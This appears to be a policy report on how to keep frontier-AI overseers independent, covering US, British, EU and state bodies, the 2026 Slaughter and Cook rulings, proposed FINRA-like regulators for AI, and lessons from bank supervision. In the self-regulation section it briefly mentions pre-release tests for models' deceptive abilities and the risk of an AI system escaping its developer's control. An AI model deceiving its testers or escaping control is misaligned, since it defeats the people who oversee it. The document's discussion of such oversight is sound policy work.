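OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models, which probably made refusal less attractive. But the same source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable order, so fear can't be the whole reason it gave in.

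Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model widely in July, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and praised the government's technical abilities. This is some evidence that the testers found problems worth fixing, though Altman also had an obvious reason to speak well of people who could delay his next model.

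An informal request is quick and avoids a legal fight over powers that may not exist, but it leaves a company with no official order to appeal. Without a published standard, the outcome can also depend on which of the president's advisers has the most influence at the time, so a developer trying to predict how officials will treat its next model would have to follow White House politics as well as its own test results. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly attacked the restrictions as a departure from the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

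### Britain's institute and Europe's AI Office

Britain's AI Security Institute has little more formal independence than CAISI. The government created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers chose the investor Ian Hogarth as the first chair of the taskforce that became the institute, and they could close the institute or change its mandate again without new legislation.

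The British institute seems to have been treated better. Ministers do not appear to have dismissed a director within days or ordered a general halt to publication. The institute also cannot block a release, so it has less power for politicians to fight over. That may be partly why they have left it alone. If so, giving it that power would make legal protection more important.

The institute may depend most on people outside Britain. It helped test Fable 5 before the launch only because Anthropic let it, and the White House has asked American developers to keep models from British testers. A law giving the institute secure funding and a director with a fixed term could protect it from interference by British ministers, but would not reduce its dependence on American companies and officials.

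The EU AI Office has far more legal power, but it is part of a Commission department, and the Commission formally takes the important decisions. EU treaties require commissioners to act independently of national governments, so a French minister cannot instruct the office to go easy on a French developer. However, the treaties do not separate the office from the commissioners, who also promote European AI and negotiate trade with the United States. A commissioner might be tempted to delay a case against an American company to get a better deal on tariffs.

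The AI Act, the EU law that gives the office its powers, sets stricter independence requirements for national authorities. Each member state must name authorities to supervise AI systems in its territory, and Article 70 requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias". However, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Act's explicit independence requirement therefore applies mainly to bodies that don't supervise the most capable models.

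The Act does provide some outside checks on the AI Office. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, can alert the office to a model that poses a serious risk across the EU. This makes it harder for the office to ignore a danger quietly, although the Commission picks the panel. A developer can also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. This is a clearer way to contest a decision than Anthropic had when it received Commerce's letter.

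### California and New York

California divides oversight between two offices. Under its 2025 law on frontier AI, developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and a court decides the penalty. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. That duty gives it less room than CAISSI has to suppress bad news.

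New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will collect reports from large developers and publish its own report each year. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no track record yet. The department is a sensible place for it because it is used to examining secretive companies. But the governor chooses the department's head, and the department raises most of its money from the firms it supervises, so it is not fully independent of either.

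Neither state gives its office the power to approve models before release, which limits both the damage a politician could do by controlling the office and the good the office could do.

In both states, an attorney general elected separately from the governor enforces the law, so a governor who wanted to protect a local AI company could not simply order a case dropped. No official in Washington has comparable protection when dealing with frontier developers. But elected prosecutors have political ambitions, which may push them towards severity. Eliot Spitzer became governor of New York in 2007 after making his name by suing Wall Street firms as attorney general, and a future attorney general might see a large AI company as a similar opportunity.

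## What forms of independence does US law still allow?

For about ninety years, Congress protected many American regulators from the president by limiting his power to fire them. It put several commissioners in charge of an agency, gave them fixed terms and allowed their removal only for neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that such limits on removal are unconstitutional for a typical regulatory agency, but on the same day it kept them for the Federal Reserve. Congress almost certainly could not give this protection to a federal AI overseer with power over developers. It can still make such a body harder for a president to control, but the remaining methods are weaker or work only for bodies with little power.

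### Why the FTC lost its protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and its statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's removal clause.

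The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to help enforce the laws. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. He also relied on his reading of history, in which the First Congress accepted in 1789 that the president could remove executive officers at will, and the Court confirmed this in 1926.

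*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided the problem by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that an agency carrying out a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC does this when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. An AI agency would also be using executive power if it set compulsory safety tests or fined a developer for failing them.

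The majority also doubted that independence takes politics out of an agency, because an agency insulated from the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress. The senators' part in the Lincoln Savings case supports this argument. But Charles Keating also got his lawyer onto the Bank Board through a presidential appointment, so more presidential control might not have helped.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She found the history much more mixed and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), predicted "chaos" from the questions left open. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) explains that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given agencies such broad powers if it had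 known that the president would control them. Congress now faces that choice with AI, knowing that if it gives a federal agency the power to block models, the president will control that power.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined. Cook denied them. No president had tried to fire a governor before. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep her in office while she fights her removal in the lower courts. Roberts wrote this opinion too. Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters joined him, so only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

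In most of the opinion, the Court interprets the Fed's statute, which allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause". It held that judges can review his reasons, that the reasons must be substantial, and that the governor must first get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A social-media post demanding Cook's resignation did not count as notice. But the Court did not fully define "cause", and it left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told Semafor that it "remains to be seen" how a second attempt would fare.

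The government had not argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in dissent. The majority responded by citing early national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and put neither under the president's control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The majority saw the Fed as a continuation of this tradition. It also quoted Alexander Hamilton's fear that a mere suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit, a concern that resembles the economists' argument about credible promises. But the majority based the exception on the age of the tradition, not on evidence that independence lowers inflation.

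Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the *Slaughter* majority, dissented in *Cook* and found the two decisions in "serious tension". *Slaughter* covers every agency that carries out a law against private parties, and the Fed does that too. She asked how history can support "both a categorical rule and a carveout", and whether other agencies might have histories of their own, but the majority did not answer. An AI testing body has no founding-era counterpart, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for one when other officials claim an exception.

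### Does the exception cover bank supervision?

The Fed also examines banks, which is the part of its work closest to AI oversight. The Court upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities", so its supervisory work seems safe for now. The same governors are responsible for interest rates and bank supervision, so a president who can't lawfully fire a governor over one can't lawfully fire her over the other.

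But the Court added that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". In *SCOTUS*, the law firm Jones Day reads this as a ban on such powers, although the Court only declined to approve them. Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy and, if not, whether they are allowed only because they already exist. A bank fined by the Fed could raise the same question in court.

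Even a favourable answer would do little for AI oversight, because the Fed is the only exception for now and Congress could not safely give it the job of overseeing models.

### What Congress can still do

*Slaughter* applies to agencies that exercise executive power. Roberts noted that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and contrasted law enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI office in the legislative branch could therefore probably test models and report to Congress under a head whom the president can't dismiss. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way, and its head has a 15-year term. Such an office could not block a release, but it would suit an arrangement in which protected testers establish the facts and politicians decide how to respond.

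The office would depend heavily on Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding. Presidents also dispute which offices belong to the legislative branch. Trump, for example, tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let her stay while she sues but has not ruled on the merits. It is also unclear whether Congress could make developers give the office's testers weeks of access to an unreleased model.

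If the testers work in an executive agency instead, Congress can protect them as civil servants. *Slaughter* did not decide whether such protection is constitutional, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the opinion's language is broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This protection has already weakened, because the president can now fire the members of the board that hears dismissed civil servants' appeals. An appeals court allowed this in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take up a former member's case, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Officials can also weaken a testing team without firing anyone, for example by moving its leaders to the White House, as they reportedly did at the US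 centre that tests AI models.

Congress could fund an overseer through fees or another fixed source of money instead of yearly appropriations. This protects the overseer better from a hostile Congress than from a hostile president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025, the acting head Trump had chosen for the bureau declined to request the next instalment. Later that year, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

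Procedural duties have a firmer legal basis. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's right to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could, for example, require an overseer to publish its test results within 60 days, with dangerous details removed. That law would make illegal an order like the one that stopped the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from publishing in June. But somebody would need the right to sue over such an order, and an agency could comply with the law by publishing a report with very little in it.

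The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain their decisions and lets courts overturn arbitrary ones. A developer whose model was blocked would have plenty of money and reason to sue. Members of the public would find it much harder to challenge a decision to let a dangerous model through, so court review protects better against overly strict decisions than overly lenient ones. Congress can also exempt an agency from the act. It has exempted export controls from most of the act's requirements, and the Commerce Department used those controls against Fable 5.

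Voting rules are another option. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act and no party could hold more than three seats, at least one member of the minority party would have to agree to every decision. The president could fire that member, however, and Cleary Gottlieb reports that many commissions already operate with only one or two members, from the same party. Requiring a minimum number of members for the commission to act might discourage such firings if developers need its approval to release models, because emptying it would stop every release. But if developers may release models unless the commission objects, a president who wants more releases would benefit from emptying it.

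States have the most freedom to create an independent AI regulator, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers and does not prevent a state from giving its regulator a secure term. Such a regulator has the best available protection from the president, but Congress can override state laws with an ordinary statute, and state offices don't have the federal government's classified intelligence.

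### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. Its directors don't work for the president, so he can't fire them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls the board of such an organisation the most robust protection from "partisan whiplash" left after *Slaughter*.

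His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. Most of them must join it to do business. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

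The SEC did not always have this much control. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. After gaps in self-regulation emerged, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Cato expects self-regulation in AI to come under federal control in the same way.

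### The proposals for AI

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June Google adopted the idea under the name "FARO", and in July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. A board of independent technical experts would lead the organisation, the industry would fund it, and the federal government would supervise it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later it would be required to release a model in the United States.

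Bloomberg reported in the same article that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies would set safety standards together with Wall Street firms, which worry about cyber attacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

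The administration then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the administration as considering the idea. An order could do only part of this. Thomas thinks a president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and favour its members when the government buys AI. Compulsory membership and binding rules would need a statute.

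Thomas's own design is much more detailed than the others. Its main features are:

- **Board:** Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers elect the industry governors together, so no company owns a seat. A new independent governor needs majority support from both groups.
- **Removal:** Only the board can remove a governor. Terms are staggered and last more than four years.
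- **Funding:** Companies that sell computing power pay a levy, within limits set by statute, and pass the cost on to their customers. The supervising agency approves the budget.
- **Veto:** The supervising agency can reject newly elected governors and must approve every rule. It can also demand a rule on a given subject and write its own if the organisation fails to respond adequately.

Thomas would build the supervising agency from CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department. He accepts that the president would control it, since *Slaughter* lets the president control any agency with such powers. The president could have the agency veto every candidate he disliked, but could not fire the governors already on the board.

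### Can a private body hold public power?

If developers needed a private body's approval to release any model, that body could destroy billions of dollars of investment by refusing. Courts generally allow private bodies to help regulate only if they remain subordinate to public officials. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The organisation that regulates American horse racing has faced similar lawsuits. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

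Thomas replies that the supervising agency should approve all rules and hear appeals before cases go to court. That may well satisfy the courts, but Cato points out that more government control brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It also brings back presidential control. The more coercive a decision is, the stronger the case for giving the government the final say, and after *Slaughter* the officials who have it serve at the president's pleasure. An AI organisation would thus be least independent when it wanted to block a model, and would have more freedom in hiring testers, choosing methods and drafting rules.

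A court might also treat the organisation as part of the government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is formally a private nonprofit, but Congress created it and the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court still applied the president's removal power to it. Thomas's board would choose most of its own members, which makes it more private than the accounting board. But he suggests that the founding statute might name the first independent governors, which would weaken that distinction.

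Cato proposes several specialised private bodies, to avoid giving one so much power. Each would sit under an agency that already works in its field, such as the cyber security agency or the health department. The bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but the government alone would decide whether to punish a company or stop a release. Cato concedes that developers might shop around for the most lenient body, and wants a common federal minimum to limit this. Some risks, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, also don't fit neatly into one agency's field.

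### Industry money and lenient enforcement

Nguyen and colleagues compare a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. Having a majority of public governors helps, but the governors' interests can shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should fund decisions about what "safe" means. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, while research institutes and civil-rights groups would do the evaluations.

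Thomas's levy on computing power would make the organisation less dependent on any one developer, but much of the money would still come from companies with a stake in the results. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell computing power. Google also builds frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI.

FINRA's record also gives some reason for concern. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", but did not label any in the first year. Fortune (2026) reports that SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. But SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so it is not neutral, and one year is a short time to judge by.

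Thomas expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This seems plausible when a rule is costly for one developer and cheap for another, but all of them might prefer leniency when a rule is costly for everyone. He would therefore also have the statute require enforcement and let the supervising agency act directly against developers. But the agency would correct the organisation's leniency only if the president wanted it to.

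### Keeping examination in government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a government regulator assisted by private firms. Federal officials would set minimum safety standards and examine every large developer from the start. Private firms could join in once a designated official certifies that enough capable firms exist. At first, each developer would choose one firm to work alongside the federal examiners. Later, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another, but federal examiners would still do a share of the work in every field.

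The private firms would not write rules or impose penalties, which largely avoids the delegation problem. Developers would pay the firms through a fund run by the regulator, and the law would cap the share of a firm's revenue that could come from one developer.

After *Slaughter*, the president would control the officials who run this system. ARI relies on the statute to limit what they can do. They could not drop a category of risk that Congress had listed, or set standards that protected the public less than before. An emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI would also leave states free to set stricter rules, so states could still regulate if the federal regulator were weak. These limits would prevent an openly lax policy more easily than they would prevent half-hearted examinations. The system would expire after nine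 years unless Congress renewed it.

Thomas doubts that Congress would give a government body the staff it needs. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and thinks Congress won't let civil servants earn that. ARI wants special hiring and pay powers, perhaps through a national laboratory. If Congress refused those powers, a private organisation might have much better examiners even though it was less independent of industry.

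### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Parliament could give the AI Security Institute's head a fixed term, protection from dismissal and power over developers in one ordinary act. In 1998 it similarly let the Bank of England set interest rates, but allowed the Treasury to give the bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. A later Parliament could repeal such an act by a simple majority.

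The European Central Bank has stronger protection, because the EU's treaties forbid it to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions, and changing the treaties requires every member state to agree. The AI Office has no such clause. EU lawmakers could move it out of the Commission into a separate agency, but the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 limits how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. An AI agency with the central bank's degree of independence and wide freedom to judge individual cases would probably need a treaty change.

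## What happened when bank supervision moved between judgement and rules?

Even when an overseer is independent, someone has to decide how much to leave to its staff's judgement. American and British bank supervisors have changed their answer several times since the 1980s, usually after a failure. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, call supervision an "uneasy and incomplete truce" between enforcing rules written elsewhere and letting officials use their power as they see fit. They expect each generation to renegotiate it.

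### From an examiner's opinion to a formal order

Suppose an American bank has tripled its lending to office developers in two years without breaking any rule. Examiners read a sample of the loan files, check how the bank valued the buildings, and ask what would happen if a third of the tenants left. They conclude that the bank lends carelessly.

This opinion goes into a confidential rating. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall score. The system is usually called CAMELS, after the initials. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and may have trouble getting approval for a merger.

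The examiners can also send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a written notice of a problem the bank should correct. The notice carries no penalty, but if the bank does nothing, the examiners may lower its rating or draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank promises specific changes. The agency can go further and issue formal orders to stop a practice, fine the bank or remove its executives. It can also close the bank, or get the authority that chartered the bank to do so.

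American agencies got most of their intermediate powers in 1966 and 1978. Before then, the legal remedies were often too drastic to use, as the former Fed governor Daniel Tarullo recounts in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*. An examiner could ask a careless bank to change, but closing it over a modest problem would have hurt its borrowers too. Milder penalties made examiners' threats believable, which made their judgement more useful.

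### Why rules are not enough

Congress has never said how safe banks should be. A perfectly safe bank would hold only government bonds and lend to nobody, so supervisors have to accept some risk of failure. But they can't confirm that a bank's chance of failing is below 1% in the way that an environmental inspector can check the soot leaving a chimney against a legal limit. Regulators therefore write rules about things they can measure, mainly capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash at short notice).

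A bank can satisfy these rules while becoming riskier. Tarullo's best example is the credit line, a promise to lend a customer money on request. Under the original international capital rules, a bank needed no capital for a line of up to a year, while a longer line counted at half its value. With a capital requirement of 8%, a bank would need $4 million of capital for a two-year line of $100 million ($100 million × 50% × 8%) and none for a 364-day line. Banks responded by offering a large share of their credit lines for just under a year.

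The zero charge was presumably based on experience with all lines of up to a year, including many that lasted only a month or two. Once banks bunched their lines just below the one-year limit, customers had longer to get into trouble and draw the money, so banks carried more risk than regulators had allowed for. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are formally "uncommitted" while privately assuring customers that they will pay. Banks don't formally report these lines, so only a supervisor inside the bank is likely to find them.

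Careless lending has the same effect. The capital charge for a mortgage assumes the bank has checked whether the borrower can pay. If it hasn't, the bank meets the requirement but holds too little capital for its actual risk.

Tarullo concludes that supervisors should keep banks about as safe as the rules were meant to make them. Where a rule exists, supervisors therefore shouldn't privately demand more than it requires or tell banks how to organise themselves. They have to use their own judgement to weigh safety against lending when there is no rule. This division of labour seems sensible, but a bank and its examiner can still disagree in good faith about how much safety a rule was meant to provide.

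### What an examiner can see but not prove

In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend distinguish between hard and soft information. An examiner can prove hard information, such as a capital ratio, to an outsider. She can observe soft information but can't prove it. For example, she may notice that a bank's risk managers are never consulted before big decisions. A bank could easily obey a rule requiring it to invite them to meetings and still not listen to them.

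Soft information is also less reliable. Suppose 5 of 100 banks are in trouble, and an examiner judges each bank correctly 80% of the time. She flags 4 of the 5 troubled banks and 19 of the 95 healthy ones, so most of the banks she flags are healthy.

Now suppose her agency acts only if a second, equally good examiner independently agrees. With this extra proof required, the agency flags on average about 4 healthy banks instead of 19, but misses about 2 troubled banks instead of 1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless demand does compared with a missed failure.

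In the model behind the post, supervisors' main advantage over rules is that they can respond flexibly to what they learn. But banks would take less risk if supervisors could commit to a harsher response than would seem sensible afterwards. This is the time inconsistency problem again, and it became very expensive in the 1980s.

### The savings and loan crisis

American thrifts, like Lincoln Savings, traditionally made fixed-rate mortgages for up to 30 years and funded them with short-term deposits. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned, and became insolvent at market prices. By 1983, paying off the depositors of failed thrifts would have cost an estimated $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only about $6 billion.

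The Federal Home Loan Bank Board therefore chose forbearance. It cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of deposits to 3% and relaxed the accounting rules so that thrifts could delay reporting losses. This had some logic, because falling interest rates could rescue a thrift whose only problem was old mortgages. But it also let owners with little to lose keep control of many insolvent thrifts.

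If a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million, closing it now would cost the insurer $5 million. But if it stays open, the owner might make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The bet loses $5 million on average, but it leaves the owner with $5 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, which is what he had before. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The insurer loses nothing if the bet succeeds and $25 million if it fails, so its expected loss rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

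More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, and taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The economist Edward Kane argued that supervisors had delayed closing thrifts because closures would expose their own mistakes and hurt their chances of a well-paid job later. Tarullo finds this explanation incomplete. Kane also blamed Congress, which pressed supervisors not to close thrifts, and ordinary examiners couldn't have overruled their superiors.

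### Prompt corrective action

In 1991 Congress limited supervisors' freedom to delay action. Its new system, prompt corrective action, sorts banks by their capital and requires supervisors to do more as capital falls. The table shows the two oldest tests. A bank that fails either test drops into the lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main consequences |
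|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital; faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Supervisors must also take at least one further step, such as forcing it to raise capital or replace its directors; executive bonuses need approval |
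| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Supervisors must generally put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Binding closure rules make the threat of closure more believable and let supervisors tell an angry senator that the law leaves them little choice. They also allow supervisors to close a bank while it still has some capital, which in theory should leave the deposit insurer with little or no loss.

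Losses remained large. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, examined confidential records of American banks from 2000 to 2023 and found that the average failure cost the insurance fund 23 cents for each dollar of the bank's assets. Only about a quarter of failing banks went through prompt corrective action first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2011 that every bank that had recently failed after going through the process had caused a loss, and that these losses were about as large, relative to assets, as those from other failures. Such comparisons can't show how many banks raised capital in time because they feared the process.

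The main weakness is that reported capital falls late. A bank with $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital counts as well capitalised on the simple ratio. If examiners make it write off $4.5 million of bad loans, it has $1.5 million of capital and $95.5 million of assets, a ratio of 1.6%, and supervisors must normally close it within 90 days. If they accept the bank's own valuation of the loans, the law requires no action. Correia and colleagues write in their revised abstract that hard information is "itself partly produced by supervision". Congress made the response to low capital nearly automatic, but examiners still had to use judgement to determine how much capital a bank had.

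Correia and colleagues also measured the effect of stricter judgement. Some state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and federal examiners tend to give lower ratings to banks in the same condition. Chance largely determined which of them led a bank's examination early in the 2008 crisis. The assignment had lasting effects because overstretched supervisors later concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

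The banks that got strict examiners reported more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4% for all the banks studied. Those that did fail closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund around 9% less relative to their assets. But the strictly supervised banks also lent less, even to types of borrower with low default rates. For this reason, Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary forbearance in a crisis can be worthwhile.

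Supervisors held back from closing banks in the 1980s, but Tarullo doubts that they did so again in 2008. The experiment suggests that some did, at least by the standards of the stricter examiners. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White estimated in 2017 that delay accounted for as much as $18.5 billion of the $49.8 billion that bank closures cost the insurer between 2007 and 2014. They recommended making banks write down bad loans sooner, so that the capital thresholds would take effect earlier.

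A supervisor who wants to act before a bank's capital falls must rely on judgement and may face political resistance. In January 2006 the American banking agencies proposed guidance to make banks more careful about commercial property loans. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property.

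### Northern Rock and the British change

Britain had no equivalent of prompt corrective action. Its Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over banking supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and relied heavily on eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to have adequate financial resources. In 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That year the prime minister, Tony Blair, also complained that respectable companies found the FSA hugely inhibiting.

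Supervision based on principles can be demanding, because an examiner can ask whether a bank's resources are adequate even if it meets every ratio. But the FSA mostly left such questions to banks' managers. It checked that banks had proper systems and controls but seldom challenged their business models.

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in Newcastle with about £100 billion of assets. It got less than a quarter of its money from ordinary depositors and raised most of the rest in financial markets, where lenders could quickly stop lending. The FSA nevertheless scheduled its full assessments of the bank three years apart, the longest interval it used, and had not asked for a programme to reduce the bank's risks. In June 2007 it let Northern Rock use its own models to calculate its capital requirement. The bank expected to need less capital as a result, and announced a 30% increase in its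 interim dividend.

Markets for mortgage funding froze in August 2007. In September, news broke that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings in Britain's first bank run since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The FSA's internal review found that supervisors had not challenged the bank enough and had not kept proper records of some important meetings. Better supervision in early 2007 might still have come too late, since a bank can't replace most of its funding in a few months.

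The FSA promised "intensive supervision" afterwards, but in 2013 Parliament replaced it and gave responsibility for the safety of banks to a new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) within the Bank of England. The PRA describes its approach as "judgement-based" and forward-looking: supervisors assess whether a bank is likely to remain safe as well as whether it complies with current rules. They place each bank at one of five stages according to how close they think it is to failure, and the stage determines what action they prepare to take. Prompt corrective action also uses stages, but it assigns them by capital ratio instead of the supervisors' opinion.

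The new authority used its judgement almost immediately. In June 2013 it announced that five large lenders had a combined capital shortfall of £27.1 billion. It calculated this by adjusting their accounts for expected future losses, the likely cost of compensating mistreated customers, and overly optimistic estimates of risk. No large British bank has collapsed since, but this is weak evidence for the value of judgement, because banks now also have to meet much higher capital requirements.

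Britain and the United States drew nearly opposite lessons. Congress told supervisors when to act because it had watched them put off closing insolvent thrifts. In Britain, where supervisors had failed to ask obvious questions, Parliament set up a body expected to ask them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the investors who funded them. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% at American banks generally, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of these deposits into long-term bonds whose value fell by roughly 6% for each percentage-point rise in interest rates.

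Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts showed about $15 billion of equity at the end of the year, but valuing its bonds at market prices would have reduced that to about minus $3 billion. The rules for banks of its size let it leave the losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital, so prompt corrective action did not apply. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it.

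SVB's supervisors at the San Francisco Fed had noticed many of its problems. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it managed liquidity. In May 2022 they told the bank that its risk management was "not effective". But they had rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and lowered the rating only in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding and had not delivered it when the bank failed.

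Vague standards don't explain all of this delay. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which put it in breach of a Fed regulation. According to the review, supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". When another of SVB's models showed too much risk from interest rates, the bank changed the model's assumptions, and again its supervisors did not respond firmly.

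The Fed's review blamed a "too deliberative" approach, in which staff kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus, and a change in policy after 2018. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement with SVB about its information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

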